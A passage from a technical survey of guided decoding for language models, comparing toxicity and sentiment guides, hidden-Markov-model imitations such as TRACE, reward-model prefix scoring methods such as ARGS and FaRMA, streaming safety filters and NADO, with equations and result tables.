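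| Guide | β | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with any toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100 | 0.149 | 0.5% | 12.6 |
| Teacher | 200 | 0.115 | 0.2% | 15.0 |
| Teacher | 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.1 |
| Distilled student | 100 | 0.160 | 1.9% | 12.7 |
| Distilled student | 200 | 0.117 | 0.5% | 15.8 |
| Distilled student | 300 | 0.097 | 0.2% | 24.5 |
| Trained on labels | 100 | 0.143 | 0.4% | 14.8 |
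| Trained on labels | 200 | 0.113 | 0.2% | 25.3 |
| Trained on labels | 300 | 0.102 | 0.2% | 45.8 |

The student's average maximum toxicity stays close to its teacher's until guidance gets very strong. The guide trained on labels is only slightly worse at moderate strength, but the gap widens as β rises. Troshin and colleagues describe it as only slightly worse overall. When toxicity is brought down to about 0.115, perplexity is 25 with this guide and 16 with the student. Gemini's undistilled guide had the same weakness to a far greater degree.

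Distillation looks worse when measured by the share of prompts with any toxic continuation. The student reaches 0.5% at a perplexity of 15.8, while the teacher reaches it at 12.6 and the guide trained on labels reaches 0.4% at 14.8. The ordering is the same with 40 candidates per step. So the student matches its teacher on typical prompts but seems to let through more of the rare toxic continuations, and preventing those is often the reason for using a toxicity guide.

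The student again stays close to its teacher on average maximum toxicity when the generators are the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the guides are based on TinyLlama.

On sentiment, the student did slightly better than the teacher. Given negative prompts, it produced positive continuations 49.8% of the time at a perplexity of 18.0. The nearest results were 48.5% at 20.4 for the teacher and 47.2% at 23.1 for the guide trained on labels. The student's lead can't be explained by training data shared with the classifier that scored the continuations. That classifier was trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the other two guides had also learned from, while the student was distilled only on Amazon reviews.

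### Why a teacher might help

Troshin and colleagues suggest that a teacher helps because it supplies one averaged target for each context. For example, if 1,000 comments open with "You are" and 200 of them are toxic, a guide trained on labels gets a target of 0 for this prefix 800 times and a target of 1 the other 200 times. It has to learn the average, 0.2, from these conflicting targets, whereas a good teacher gives it a target of about 0.2 every time.

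They don't test this conjecture, but it is plausible and would explain why the benefit grows with β. Noisy targets leave small random errors in the scores, and strong guidance magnifies them.

Averaging would leave any label shift in place, however, since 0.2 is still how often *people's* comments turned out toxic.

The student's training prefixes came from the same human-written comments and reviews that its teacher had learned from, so it didn't learn from generated text either. It still steered GPT-2 about as well as the teacher on most measures, so any gap between the two on GPT-2's writing did limited damage over 20 tokens. This is reassuring about the student's ability to copy its teacher on unfamiliar text, but nobody checked whether the teacher's scores on that text were right.

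### TRACE and a simplified generator

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, build a simple imitation of the generator and calculate how the imitation's texts would turn out, whereas RAD and FUDGE learn directly how labelled texts turn out.

The imitation is a hidden Markov model (HMM). It is always in one of 4,096 states, which are unrelated to the generator's hidden-state vectors. At each step it moves to a new state using one table of probabilities, then draws a token using a second table specific to that state. The probabilities of later tokens depend only on the current state, so computing them from that state doesn't require the earlier tokens.

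TRACE's attribute classifier is equally simple. Every token has a weight between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text is non-toxic is the product of its tokens' weights. For a text of 20 tokens, that probability is 0.82 if each token has a weight of 0.99, and 0.36 if each has a weight of 0.95.

These two simplifications make it possible to compute the sum over all continuations exactly. Let B_t(z) be the expected product of the weights still to come if the HMM is in state z after t tokens. After the last token B is 1, and earlier values follow by working backwards:

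B_t(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) · [Σ p(x | z′) w(x)] · B_{t+1}(z′)

The outer sum covers the next states z′ and the inner one covers the vocabulary. Software computes these values once and stores them. During generation, the score of a candidate is

p(a | prefix + x) = (product of the weights so far, including x) · Σ p(z | prefix + x) · B_t(z)

and the whole procedure adds about 10% to the generation time. Sampling 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large to train the HMM took about 18 hours, and the training took another two. A new attribute then needs only a new set of weights, which takes about 10 seconds to fit.

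In principle, this design avoids much of the label shift in guides that learn from reviews or comments. The continuations in the sum come from an HMM that imitates GPT-2, so the score estimates how GPT-2 would finish the text, as the Bayes factorisation requires. But the calculation is exact only for the HMM, which is a crude copy. The classifier is also crude, because it ignores word order. Its cross-entropy against Perspective's scores was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier.

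Despite this, TRACE cut GPT-2's average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187 on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. Weng and colleagues also report lower toxicity than GeDi, DExperts and PPLM, but that ranking is unreliable. They took most of the competing figures from older papers, and Perspective's scores change over time, which is why Deng and Raffel rescored every method in their comparison. In the TRACE results, PPLM appears to make GPT-2 more toxic, at 0.520, but this may only reflect outdated scores.

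The HMM's biggest weakness is that everything it retains about the prefix has to fit into a choice among 4,096 states, which is at most 12 bits of information. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changes the HMM's predictions, although "season" should become much less likely. The paper's method, LTLA, uses GPT-2's hidden state to set the probabilities of the HMM's states, then updates them for each candidate with one HMM step, which takes little compute.

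LTLA reduced the HMM's next-token perplexity by 60%, but steering improved much less. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.163 with a stricter setting of TRACE to 0.152 with LTLA, and the perplexity of the steered text stayed at 29.8. Even this small gain may not come from the features, because Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained LTLA's toxicity model on GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts training prompts, whereas TRACE's HMM was trained on samples generated without a prompt.

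### Three ways to train the imitation

A better imitation of the generator, it seems, doesn't always make a much better guide. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation*, go further and argue that the usual measure of a good imitation is the wrong one to optimise. ("TPM" stands for tractable probabilistic model, a class that includes HMMs.)

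TRACE's HMM, q, was trained by maximum likelihood, which raises the average of log q(x) over texts x sampled from GPT-2. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, point out that this is already a form of distillation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from GPT-2's distribution p to the HMM's is

KL(p ‖ q) = average of log p(x) − average of log q(x)

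with both averages over GPT-2's texts. The HMM can't affect the first term, so raising the second is the same as reducing the divergence.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compare this with two objectives that use GPT-2's probabilities directly. The first reverses the divergence:

maximise −KL(q ‖ p) + 0.3 · H(q)

Here the HMM generates the texts and GPT-2 scores them, so the HMM loses out whenever it produces something that GPT-2 finds improbable. H(q) is the entropy of the HMM's distribution, a measure of its variety, and including it stops the HMM from producing the same few safe texts. The second objective is a squared error on GPT-2's own samples:

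minimise the average of (log q(x) − log p(x))²

Likelihood training penalises the HMM for giving a sampled text too much probability only indirectly, through the requirement that its probabilities add up to one. The squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally.

The reversed divergence is appealing for guidance because TRACE scores a candidate by averaging over the continuations that the *HMM* would produce, and likelihood training never examines those. In one example, GPT-2 gives "arena" a high probability as the next word. The likelihood-trained HMM gives "of bloodshed" a high probability after "arena" and the harmless alternatives too little, so TRACE suppresses the word and writes a comma instead. With either of the other objectives, "arena" gets a milder penalty and remains the preferred word.

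### Overconfident guidance

TRACE has its own form of guidance strength. If c is the guide's score for a candidate, the decoder multiplies the candidate's probability by

c′ = σ(α · ln(c / (1 − c)))

which raises the odds c/(1 − c) to the power α and converts the result back to a probability. At α = 1, c′ equals c. At α = 3, scores of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.015 and 0.0014, so a ratio of 2 grows to about 11, while scores of 0.9 and 0.8 both end up close to 1. Strong guidance therefore magnifies differences between low scores and flattens those between high ones.

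Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested four HMMs on RealToxicityPrompts. Two were trained by likelihood: the original TRACE model and a model with 2,048 states that they trained by gradient descent. As α increased from 1 to 5, perplexity rose from 36.7 to 206.6 with the first and from 38.0 to 656.7 with the second. The other two HMMs were trained with the reversed divergence and the squared error. At α = 3, their perplexity was still low, at 27.5 and 26.5 respectively, and their toxicity remained competitive.

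Average perplexity can exaggerate such differences, because a few broken texts with enormous values can dominate it. In a test with 512 states, two likelihood-trained HMMs fitted GPT-2's text almost equally well, yet one led to a perplexity of 7,355 and the other to 55.7. The first had the best likelihood of all the models in that test and the worst perplexity. Counting failed outputs is more robust, and here too the objectives differ clearly:

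| Training objective | Highest score of any HMM state | Empty outputs | Outputs of three words or fewer | Outputs with perplexity above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (original TRACE) | 0.999 | 1.33% | 6.45% | 0.86% |
| Likelihood (gradient descent) | 1.000 | 1.48% | 6.55% | 0.84% |
| Reversed divergence | 0.347 | 0.33% | 0.34% | 0.23% |
| Squared error | 0.167 | 0.35% | 0.47% | 0.22% |

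The second column suggests why so many outputs were short. A state's score is the expected probability that the next 32 tokens will be non-toxic. In the likelihood-trained HMMs, the highest-scoring state is the one that produces the end-of-text marker. The HMM can never leave this state, so nothing toxic can follow, and its score is about 1. The average state in the original TRACE model scores 0.069. If one candidate leads to the end state and another to an average one, the guide favours ending the text by a factor of about 14 at α = 1 and about 2,500 at α = 3. With the squared-error model, the guide favours no state over the average by more than a factor of about 34 at α = 3.

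The likelihood-trained HMM is in a sense right to treat the end of the text as safe, since a finished text can't become toxic. The bigger error is probably its average estimate of a 7% chance of staying non-toxic. That is far too low, because unguided GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text among 25 for only about a quarter of the prompts, so most of its continuations are harmless. The classifier's weights contribute to the underestimate, because Weng and colleagues deliberately fitted them to stricter scores than Perspective's. An underestimate shared by all candidates mostly cancels, but it doesn't apply to the end-of-text marker, so the guide favours ending the text early. GeDi's toxicity guide did too, for a similar reason.

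The other two objectives give average scores that are just as low, at 0.055 and 0.058, so the guide is still inaccurate in absolute terms. But they make its states less different from one another, and strong guidance works much better when the differences are smaller. Distillation appeared to have a similar effect on Gemini, whose scores became more moderate from word to word.

All four HMMs learned only from text that GPT-2 Large had written. The likelihood-trained ones still became overconfident, so training on the generator's own text was not enough to prevent it. The cleanest comparison is between the squared-error model and the likelihood model trained by gradient descent, which have different losses but the same number of states, the same optimiser and the same kind of GPT-2 samples.

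Prefix shift may still have contributed, because the training samples were generated without prompts or guidance, while the test used web prompts and strong steering. But the squared-error model faced the same shift and rarely failed. Distillation alone is not a remedy, since the likelihood-trained HMMs were also distilled from GPT-2.

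## Can a model trained on finished texts judge unfinished ones?

A distilled guide copies its teacher's scores for prefixes, so those scores need to be meaningful. But some potential teachers have been trained to score only finished texts. The main example is the reward model, a network that predicts which of two complete answers people would prefer. Developers already train reward models to fine-tune chatbots, and several methods reuse them as guides.

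### From ranking answers to scoring prefixes

The training data for a reward model consist of prompts with two complete answers each, and a record of which answer someone preferred. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is

loss = − ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is the model's score for a whole answer. The sigmoid turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the winner. A difference of 3 means about 95%.

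ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in 2024, turns a reward model into a guide with no further training. It adds each candidate x to the prefix, scores the result, and picks the token with the highest value of

ln p(x | prefix) + β · r(prefix + x)

A reward model trained on finished texts can produce a score for an unfinished one because it accepts text of any length. Using it this way is also convenient, since one existing reward model can steer many generators.

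### The arbitrary-score theorem

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry training on complete answers lets the scores of prefixes take any value. An answer's score is the sum of the changes made by each token. The loss depends only on this total, and many sets of changes have the same total but give the prefixes different scores.

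Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, and a reward model gives these scores:

| Answer | Score after the first word | Score of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it releases chlorine gas." | −3 | 2 |
| "Yes, they clean better together." | 1 | −1 |

The ranking of the complete answers is right, and the loss is only 0.05. Swapping the two first-word scores wouldn't change the loss. But if the generator gives "No" and "Yes" equal probability, ARGS picks "Yes", which rules out the correct answer, and even a decoder that samples at β = 1 picks "Yes" 98% of the time.

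The theorem is about the loss, but a real network uses the same weights to score "No" as to score the whole answer, so its scores aren't independent. It may therefore score prefixes sensibly even though nothing in training requires it. The theorem also doesn't apply to RAD, whose loss covers every prefix, although Rashid and colleagues group RAD with ARGS.

### How bad are the scores in practice?

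Rashid and colleagues ran a check on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut some pairs to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length and asked two people which summary looked more promising. The reward model's rankings matched theirs on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 43% to 50% of the shortened ones. There were about ten pairs at each length, so these results are only suggestive.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a much larger test, using seven ordinary reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They picked the preferred answer 84% to 94% of the time when given both answers in full, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each. Guessing would give 50%. A different training method raised the largest model's accuracy on the first halves from 60% to 89%, so they did contain the necessary information.

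Other measurements look better. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, over 50 prompts, a reward model's score after the first block of tokens had a correlation of 0.51 with its final score, rising to 0.97 by the third block. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 for the first 100 tokens, but that figure is inflated because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens. Such correlations may also be high partly because some prompts get better answers than others, a difference that doesn't help a guide choose between two tokens after the same prefix.

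Part of the disagreement probably comes from where each test reads the score. Nikulkov's ordinary reward models are trained to give a score at the end-of-text marker, but the test reads their output at a word in the middle, where it was never trained. The reward model in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* is based on DeBERTa, which produces its score at the same position however long the text is. The near-chance results may therefore overstate the problem for models like this one.

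Still, the damage can be visible in finished texts. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied ARGS to two small Llama models on school mathematics problems. Guidance lowered the larger model's accuracy from 61.5% to 55.0% and the smaller one's from 54.0% to 45.5%.

### Letting prefixes inherit the label

The simplest fix is to give every prefix the label of its finished text, as FUDGE does. Rashid and colleagues' method, PARGS, trains on pairs of equally long prefixes and treats the one from the preferred answer as the winner. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the approximate probability that a training answer starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. The probability is only approximate because one score per prefix can't reproduce every possible set of pairwise probabilities.

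For yes-or-no labels, a prefix's score is the chance that the finished text will succeed, as in FUDGE. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proves this for squared error on solutions to mathematics problems, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution the same way. In each case the score depends on how the training texts continue, so label shift remains if people wrote those texts.

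Inherited labels improved on ARGS in summarization but not in dialogue. With GPT-2 Large writing summaries and both methods always choosing the top token, PARGS, which uses these labels, raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.06, as measured by a separate reward model on the complete summaries. The two methods tied in dialogue with Llama 2 7B. Scoring ten candidates per step added 4.3 times the generator's own computation for GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times for Llama 2.

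Xie and colleagues found that ARGS did slightly worse when its reward model was trained on inherited labels. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, the average reward was 2.72 with an ordinary reward model and 2.62 with one trained on inherited labels. GPT-4 judged the guided answers at least as good as unguided ones in 53% of cases with the ordinary model and 48% with the other. The differences are small, but the ordinary model also did better with a 3-billion-parameter generator.

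### Adding a reference model

Xie and colleagues suggest that inherited labels can teach a model to reward superficial patterns. A good answer may open badly, but its opening still inherits the winning label. Their method, SP-PRM, checks each pair of prefixes with a second reward model, trained on complete answers. If the second model scores the losing answer's prefix higher, SP-PRM discards the pair. Otherwise, it gives the pair more weight when the gap between the two scores is larger. A pair with a gap of 6 counts about 40 times as much as one with a gap near zero.

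SP-PRM raised the ARGS reward with Llama 3 8B to 2.85 and the share of wins and ties to 55%. On the mathematics problems, it brought the larger model's accuracy back to 61.0%, about the same as without guidance. It changes only the training, so decoding takes as long as before.

This repair is somewhat circular, because the reference model is itself a full-text reward model, and the theorem does not constrain its scores on prefixes. Xie and colleagues defend it by showing that large reward models agree with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of prefix pairs. But the filter also removes cases where a weak opening, such as "The food was awful, but", leads to a better answer, so a score becomes partly a forecast of the finished text and partly a judgement of the text so far.

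The other half of their aim, which they call score consistency, is too strict because it requires every prefix of a better answer to score at least as high as the equally long prefix of a worse one. Suppose the best and worst of three answers begin with "I" and the middle one begins with "We". Then "I" must score at least as high as "We", and "We" at least as high as "I", so the two scores must be equal and the guide can't rank one above the other. Training moved the models only slightly towards this goal. At 50 tokens, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 60% to at most 65%.

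### Predicting the final score

A prefix score can also be a forecast of the score that the finished text will get. Nikulkov adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. The more important one is

Σ (r(prefix) − r(complete answer))²

summed over all prefixes of an answer. Training treats the complete answer's score as a fixed target, so the prefix scores move towards it and not the other way round. The best score for a prefix is then the average final score of the training answers that begin with it. The second term penalises jumps between neighbouring prefixes.

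Accuracy on complete answers changed by at most one percentage point. Accuracy on half-answers rose from 52% to 74% with 8 billion parameters, but only from 52% to 58% with 1.7 billion. A small guide may therefore gain much less from this method than a large one. A guide must also rank candidates that differ by a single token, which is harder than ranking two half-answers.

Some developers already have a model that makes such forecasts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that fine-tunes a generator to earn high rewards for finished texts. During training, it also fits a value model, which predicts from each partial output the eventual reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original generator. Developers usually discard the value model after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to guide the fine-tuned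 generator. Because the value model scores partial texts by how that generator would continue them, it has less label shift than a model trained on people's answers.

The method combines the value model with Monte Carlo tree search. Before choosing each token, the search extends many continuations, scores them with the value model and concentrates on the promising ones. The decoder then favours the token that the search explored most. The test task was to continue negative prompts in a positive way, starting from a GPT-2 Large already trained for this with PPO.

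| Decoding method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Value model, no search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Search with the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |

The value model beats the reward model, as the theory predicts, but most of the gain comes from searching. The reward model was an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, and its scores for partial texts were evidently informative.

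Using the value model without search is closest to ordinary guided decoding, and it did poorly. In a chatbot test, it cut the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89. But this version sampled from the top candidates using only their value scores and ignored the generator's probabilities, so it isn't a fair test of a FUDGE-style guide. However, Liu, Cohen and colleagues estimate that the search makes decoding 2S times as slow, where S is the number of simulations per token. That is 100 times as slow in the sentiment test, before savings from reusing earlier searches.

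### Scoring the best possible completion

Rashid and colleagues argue in their later paper that both inherited labels and averages can favour the wrong prefix. Suppose the best answer and two poor ones begin with "Well", and a mediocre answer begins with "Yes". If the training data pair the mediocre answer once with each of the others, "Well" wins one of the three comparisons. Inherited labels then favour "Yes", although only "Well" can lead to the best answer.

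Their method, FaRMA, instead scores a prefix by its best possible completion. Checking every completion is impossible, so training enforces a local rule:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens x of V(prefix + x)

FaRMA's training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on complete answers and a squared penalty when a prefix's score differs from the highest score among its one-token extensions. If these scores match everywhere, the score of the best complete answer passes back one token at a time to every prefix that can lead to it. Finding the highest score is practical because FaRMA scores every possible next token in one call.

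Whether the best completion is the right target depends on guidance strength. Suppose the aim is to sample complete answers in proportion to p(answer) · e^(β · r(answer)), which is the usual target of reward-based fine-tuning. The exact score for a prefix is then

V(prefix) = (1/β) · ln(average of e^(β · r(complete answer)))

where the average is over the generator's own continuations. Rashid and colleagues give an example in which one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The different meanings of a score then give different choices:

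| Meaning of the score | Risky prefix | Safe prefix | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the other | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Average final reward | 0 | 4 | Safe |
| Best possible reward | 6 | 4 | Risky |
| Exact score at β = 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 | Safe |
| Exact score at β = 1 | 5.3 | 4 | Risky |

Under weak guidance the average is a good approximation, because later steps will do little to avoid the −6. Under strong guidance the score of the best completion is a better approximation. Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's score shouldn't depend on the generator at all, but the exact score does depend on it.

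The best-completion score has two further weaknesses. First, almost any opening can lead to an excellent answer if the writer changes course, so even a perfectly accurate score would barely distinguish between early tokens. Second, FaRMA applies its rule only to prefixes of preferred answers, but the maximum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the model overrates a token that no training answer contains at that point, nothing corrects the error, and the maximum carries the error back to earlier prefixes.

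FaRMA nonetheless did well in tests on Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and on dialogue, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia:

| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes | Reward, dialogue | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| Generator fine-tuned with PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

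The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.22, so PARGS's advantage over ARGS could be chance. FaRMA's lead on summaries is clearer, and so is its speed advantage. But FaRMA differs from PARGS in both its one-call design and its loss. Rashid and colleagues don't test the one-call design with inherited labels, so FaRMA's higher reward may not come from best-completion scoring.

### Judging answers as they stream

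Safety filters that check a chatbot's answer as it is written face the same problem as guides. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how the accuracy of these filters depends on the share of the answer available. The researchers collected 41,944 answers, 3.7% of them harmful, from seven open-weight models. They trained five classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on the first 10% of each answer, the first 20%, and so on.

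The main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when harmful answers rank above harmless ones. After reading 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer score. Four of the five made most of their improvement over the prompt-only score within the first 10% of the answer.

Classifiers trained only on finished texts can judge unfinished ones fairly well, at least when the task is detecting harmfulness. Harmfulness is an easy case, because a chatbot's first words often show whether it is refusing or complying. The prompt also helps a lot. From the prompt alone, four of the five classifiers reached 55% to 72% of their score on complete answers. The fifth, Llama Guard, scored only 0.052 from the prompt alone, although it was the best on complete answers at 0.885.

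Other recent filters are trained to handle partial text. *SentGuard* (2026) trains its filter first on full conversations, then on prefixes that end with a complete sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its filter to forecast the harmfulness of likely continuations, and reports an F1 score of 81.9 on streamed answers, compared with 80.4 for an existing streaming filter. The filter in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) can wait until it has flagged k tokens before it stops an answer, so single errors do less harm. A guide can't wait in this way, because every score immediately affects the next token.

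### What a full-text teacher passes on

Suppose a developer distils the bleach-and-vinegar reward model into a fast guide by training it to match the reward model's score at every prefix, as Gemini does. A perfect student would give "No" a score of −3 and "Yes" a score of 1, so it would steer towards the dangerous answer even though its distillation loss is zero. A larger student or more training text would only bring an imperfect student closer to these scores.

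Gemini's teacher has a milder form of the problem because its label loss constrains only the average of its scores. RAD is a safer teacher in this respect.

A full-text reward model can still be useful as a teacher if the student learns from its scores for complete texts:

loss = Σ (student(prefix) − teacher(complete text))²

This loss is the main term Nikulkov adds, applied to a separate student. The student's best score for a prefix is the average of the teacher's scores for the complete texts that begin with it. In the example, "No" now gets 2 and "Yes" gets −1, regardless of how the teacher scores those words alone. But the average covers only the endings in the training corpus, so this loss doesn't remove label shift.

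## Does it help to train the guide on the generator's own text?

The obvious remedy for label shift is to train the guide on texts whose endings come from the generator. Developers can sample texts from the generator, label them with a rule or a classifier, and train the guide on the labeled texts. This also removes the part of prefix shift that comes from the difference between human and generated prose.

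### FUDGE's two kinds of data

FUDGE already trained its guides on the generator's own text for two of its tasks. Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium and trained both the couplet guide and the topic guide on them. For couplets, they took passages of roughly 10 to 30 syllables and cut up to ten syllables from the end, so the classifiers had to predict the missing part. The samples contained essentially no correct couplets, but the guide could still learn the task because it consisted of separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and the decoder added their log-probabilities.

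For the third task, translating informal Spanish into more formal English, the guide learned from text the generator hadn't written. Its training data was the entertainment and music section of GYAFC, a corpus of formal and informal English sentences. It then steered Marian, a translation model, on transcribed Spanish conversations. The mismatch therefore comes from the training data, and FUDGE's method doesn't require it.

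One drawback of generated text is that it tends to be repetitive. When Yang and Klein fine-tuned GPT-2 itself on the topic samples, Dist-1 fell from 0.35 to 0.29, and they suspect that fine-tuning amplified the samples' repetition. A guide is less prone to this problem because it only learns to classify the samples, and training it doesn't change the generator's own probabilities.

### NADO

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, turned sampling from the generator into a general method, NADO. It starts with an oracle C, a rule or classifier that returns 1 if a finished text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate of a prefix is the probability that the generator, writing freely from there, produces a text that passes:

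R(prefix) = Σ p(c | prefix) · C(prefix + c)

The sum covers every continuation c. The guided distribution is

q(x | prefix) = p(x | prefix) · R(prefix + x) / R(prefix)

This is the Bayes factorisation again, with R as the guide's score and a guidance strength of 1. Meng and colleagues add a sense in which it is optimal. Among all distributions that produce only passing texts, q is the closest to the generator, at a divergence of KL(q ‖ p) = ln(1/R), where R is the success rate before the first token. If a fifth of unguided texts pass, the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.6. (The paper has the divergence the other way round, as KL(p ‖ q), but that would be infinite whenever the generator can produce a failing text.)

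A small network approximates R. For each input, Meng and colleagues sample texts from the generator and label each one with the oracle. Up to this point, the training works as in FUDGE.

The new ingredient is a consistency penalty. An exact success rate has to agree with itself from one token to the next:

R(prefix) = Σ p(x | prefix) · R(prefix + x)

In the "The waiter was" example, the three candidates had products of 0.40, 0.03 and 0.10, so the prefix's score should be their sum, 0.53. If the guide outputs 0.7 instead, at least one of its four scores is wrong, and training can reduce the mismatch without another label. NADO treats the two sides of the equation as yes-or-no probabilities and penalises the KL divergence between them. This penalty also covers candidates that don't appear in the sampled text, which the label loss ignores, but it constrains only the weighted average of the candidates'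 scores.

### How errors build up over a text

Suppose that the guide's score is within a factor δ of the true success rate at every prefix. For texts of L tokens, Meng and colleagues prove that

KL(exact guided distribution ‖ actual guided distribution) < (2L + 2) ln δ

If the guide also satisfies the consistency equation exactly, the bound falls to 2 ln δ, regardless of the text's length. The products at each step then add up to one without rescaling, so the intermediate scores cancel and only the first and last remain. Without exact consistency, the products must be divided by their sum, which can add an error of up to 2 ln δ at each step. With errors of up to 10% and a text of 50 tokens, the bound is 0.19 with exact consistency and 9.7 without it.

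Both bounds assume that the error stays within δ at *every* prefix, including prefixes absent from the training samples, but training only lowers the average loss on sampled prefixes. If a prefix can no longer succeed, its true score is zero, and any positive score from the guide breaks the assumption. The bounds therefore assume that prefix shift has done no harm. They also apply to a guidance strength of 1, which few later systems use.

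More recent theory supports the distinction between consistent and inconsistent guides. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) considers a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a target of texts without any *c*. Suppose the guide is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%. Each letter of the guided output is then *a* with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The divergence is only about 0.06 over 50 letters, far below the bound of 9.7, but reaches 1.1 over 1,000 letters. The paper shows that such errors don't build up if the guide's scores are exact for *some* target, even a slightly wrong one. It adds that a guide trained by ordinary regression has no particular reason to meet this condition, which is an argument for NADO's penalty.

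A second example shows that a guide can fail to steer even when the errors in its scores are small. After each token, this guide gives the score that was correct one token earlier. That score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is the same for every candidate token, so the guide has no effect on which one is chosen.

Rohatgi and colleagues' own remedy is to let the decoder delete tokens as well as add them. The probability of deleting a token depends on the guide's score for the current prefix. If an exact check of the finished text is available, the output converges to the right distribution even though the guide's scores are imperfect. But the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the text's length, which is slow for a method meant to be fast.

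### When few samples succeed

Sampling from the generator works poorly if the attribute is rare, because nearly every label is 0. NADO's answer is to sample from a partly trained guided generator, q̂, and multiply each text's loss by an importance weight:

weight = p(text) / q̂(text)

Texts that guidance made more common get lower weights, so the expected loss is the same as with unguided samples. Suppose 1% of unguided texts pass and guidance raises this to 50%, without otherwise changing their distribution. Each passing text then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each failing text a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted success rate is still 1%, but the guide has many more passing texts to learn from.

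The weights become hard to use when guidance is strong. In the "The waiter was" example at strength 5, "friendly" would get a weight of 0.5/0.963, or about 0.52, and "rude" a weight of about 17,000. The weights also multiply across the tokens in a sample, so one unusual sample can dominate a batch.

Meng and colleagues tested the idea on CommonGen, which requires writing a sentence that uses a given set of everyday words. The generator was a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. It received the words in one version of the task, but in the harder version only the guide received them. They first trained the guide to make passing texts more likely, in a "warm-up" stage, and then used importance-weighted training.

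| System | Required words used | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without the words | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| + warm-up guide | 79.7% | 20.9 |
| + warm-up and NADO training | 96.1% | 26.2 |
| Generator with the words | 87.0% | 23.5 |
| + NADO training | 97.1% | 30.8 |

The guide works even when the unguided generator very rarely succeeds. Removing the consistency penalty didn't reduce the use of the required words, but sentence quality declined as training went on. These results don't show that the generator's own text is better training material than other text, because Meng and colleagues had no FUDGE guide to compare with on this task.

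### The translation comparison

They did have one for formal translation, which is the closest thing to a direct test. The BLEU references are fluent translations, and formality is the average probability from a separate classifier.

| System | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Marian, unguided | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO, ordinary samples | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, samples at temperature 5/4 | 21.04 | 0.53 |
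| NADO, samples at temperature 5/3 | 20.77 | 0.52 |

Marian's eight samples per sentence were usually identical, so the higher temperatures make them more varied. A weight in the loss corrects for the change.

NADO scores about three BLEU points higher than FUDGE and slightly higher on formality. Meng and colleagues conjecture that FUDGE does worse because its classifier was trained on text that differs from what Marian generates. This is reasonable, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the gain to that mismatch. NADO's guide has access to the Spanish sentence through Marian's own encoder, which is an obvious advantage on BLEU, while FUDGE's classifier receives only the English prefix. NADO's guide is also a three-layer transformer decoder instead of a small recurrent network, and it is trained with the consistency penalty. Its 80,000 training samples are translations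 of sentences from the same collection of conversations as the test, so they match the test in subject matter as well as being generated by Marian.

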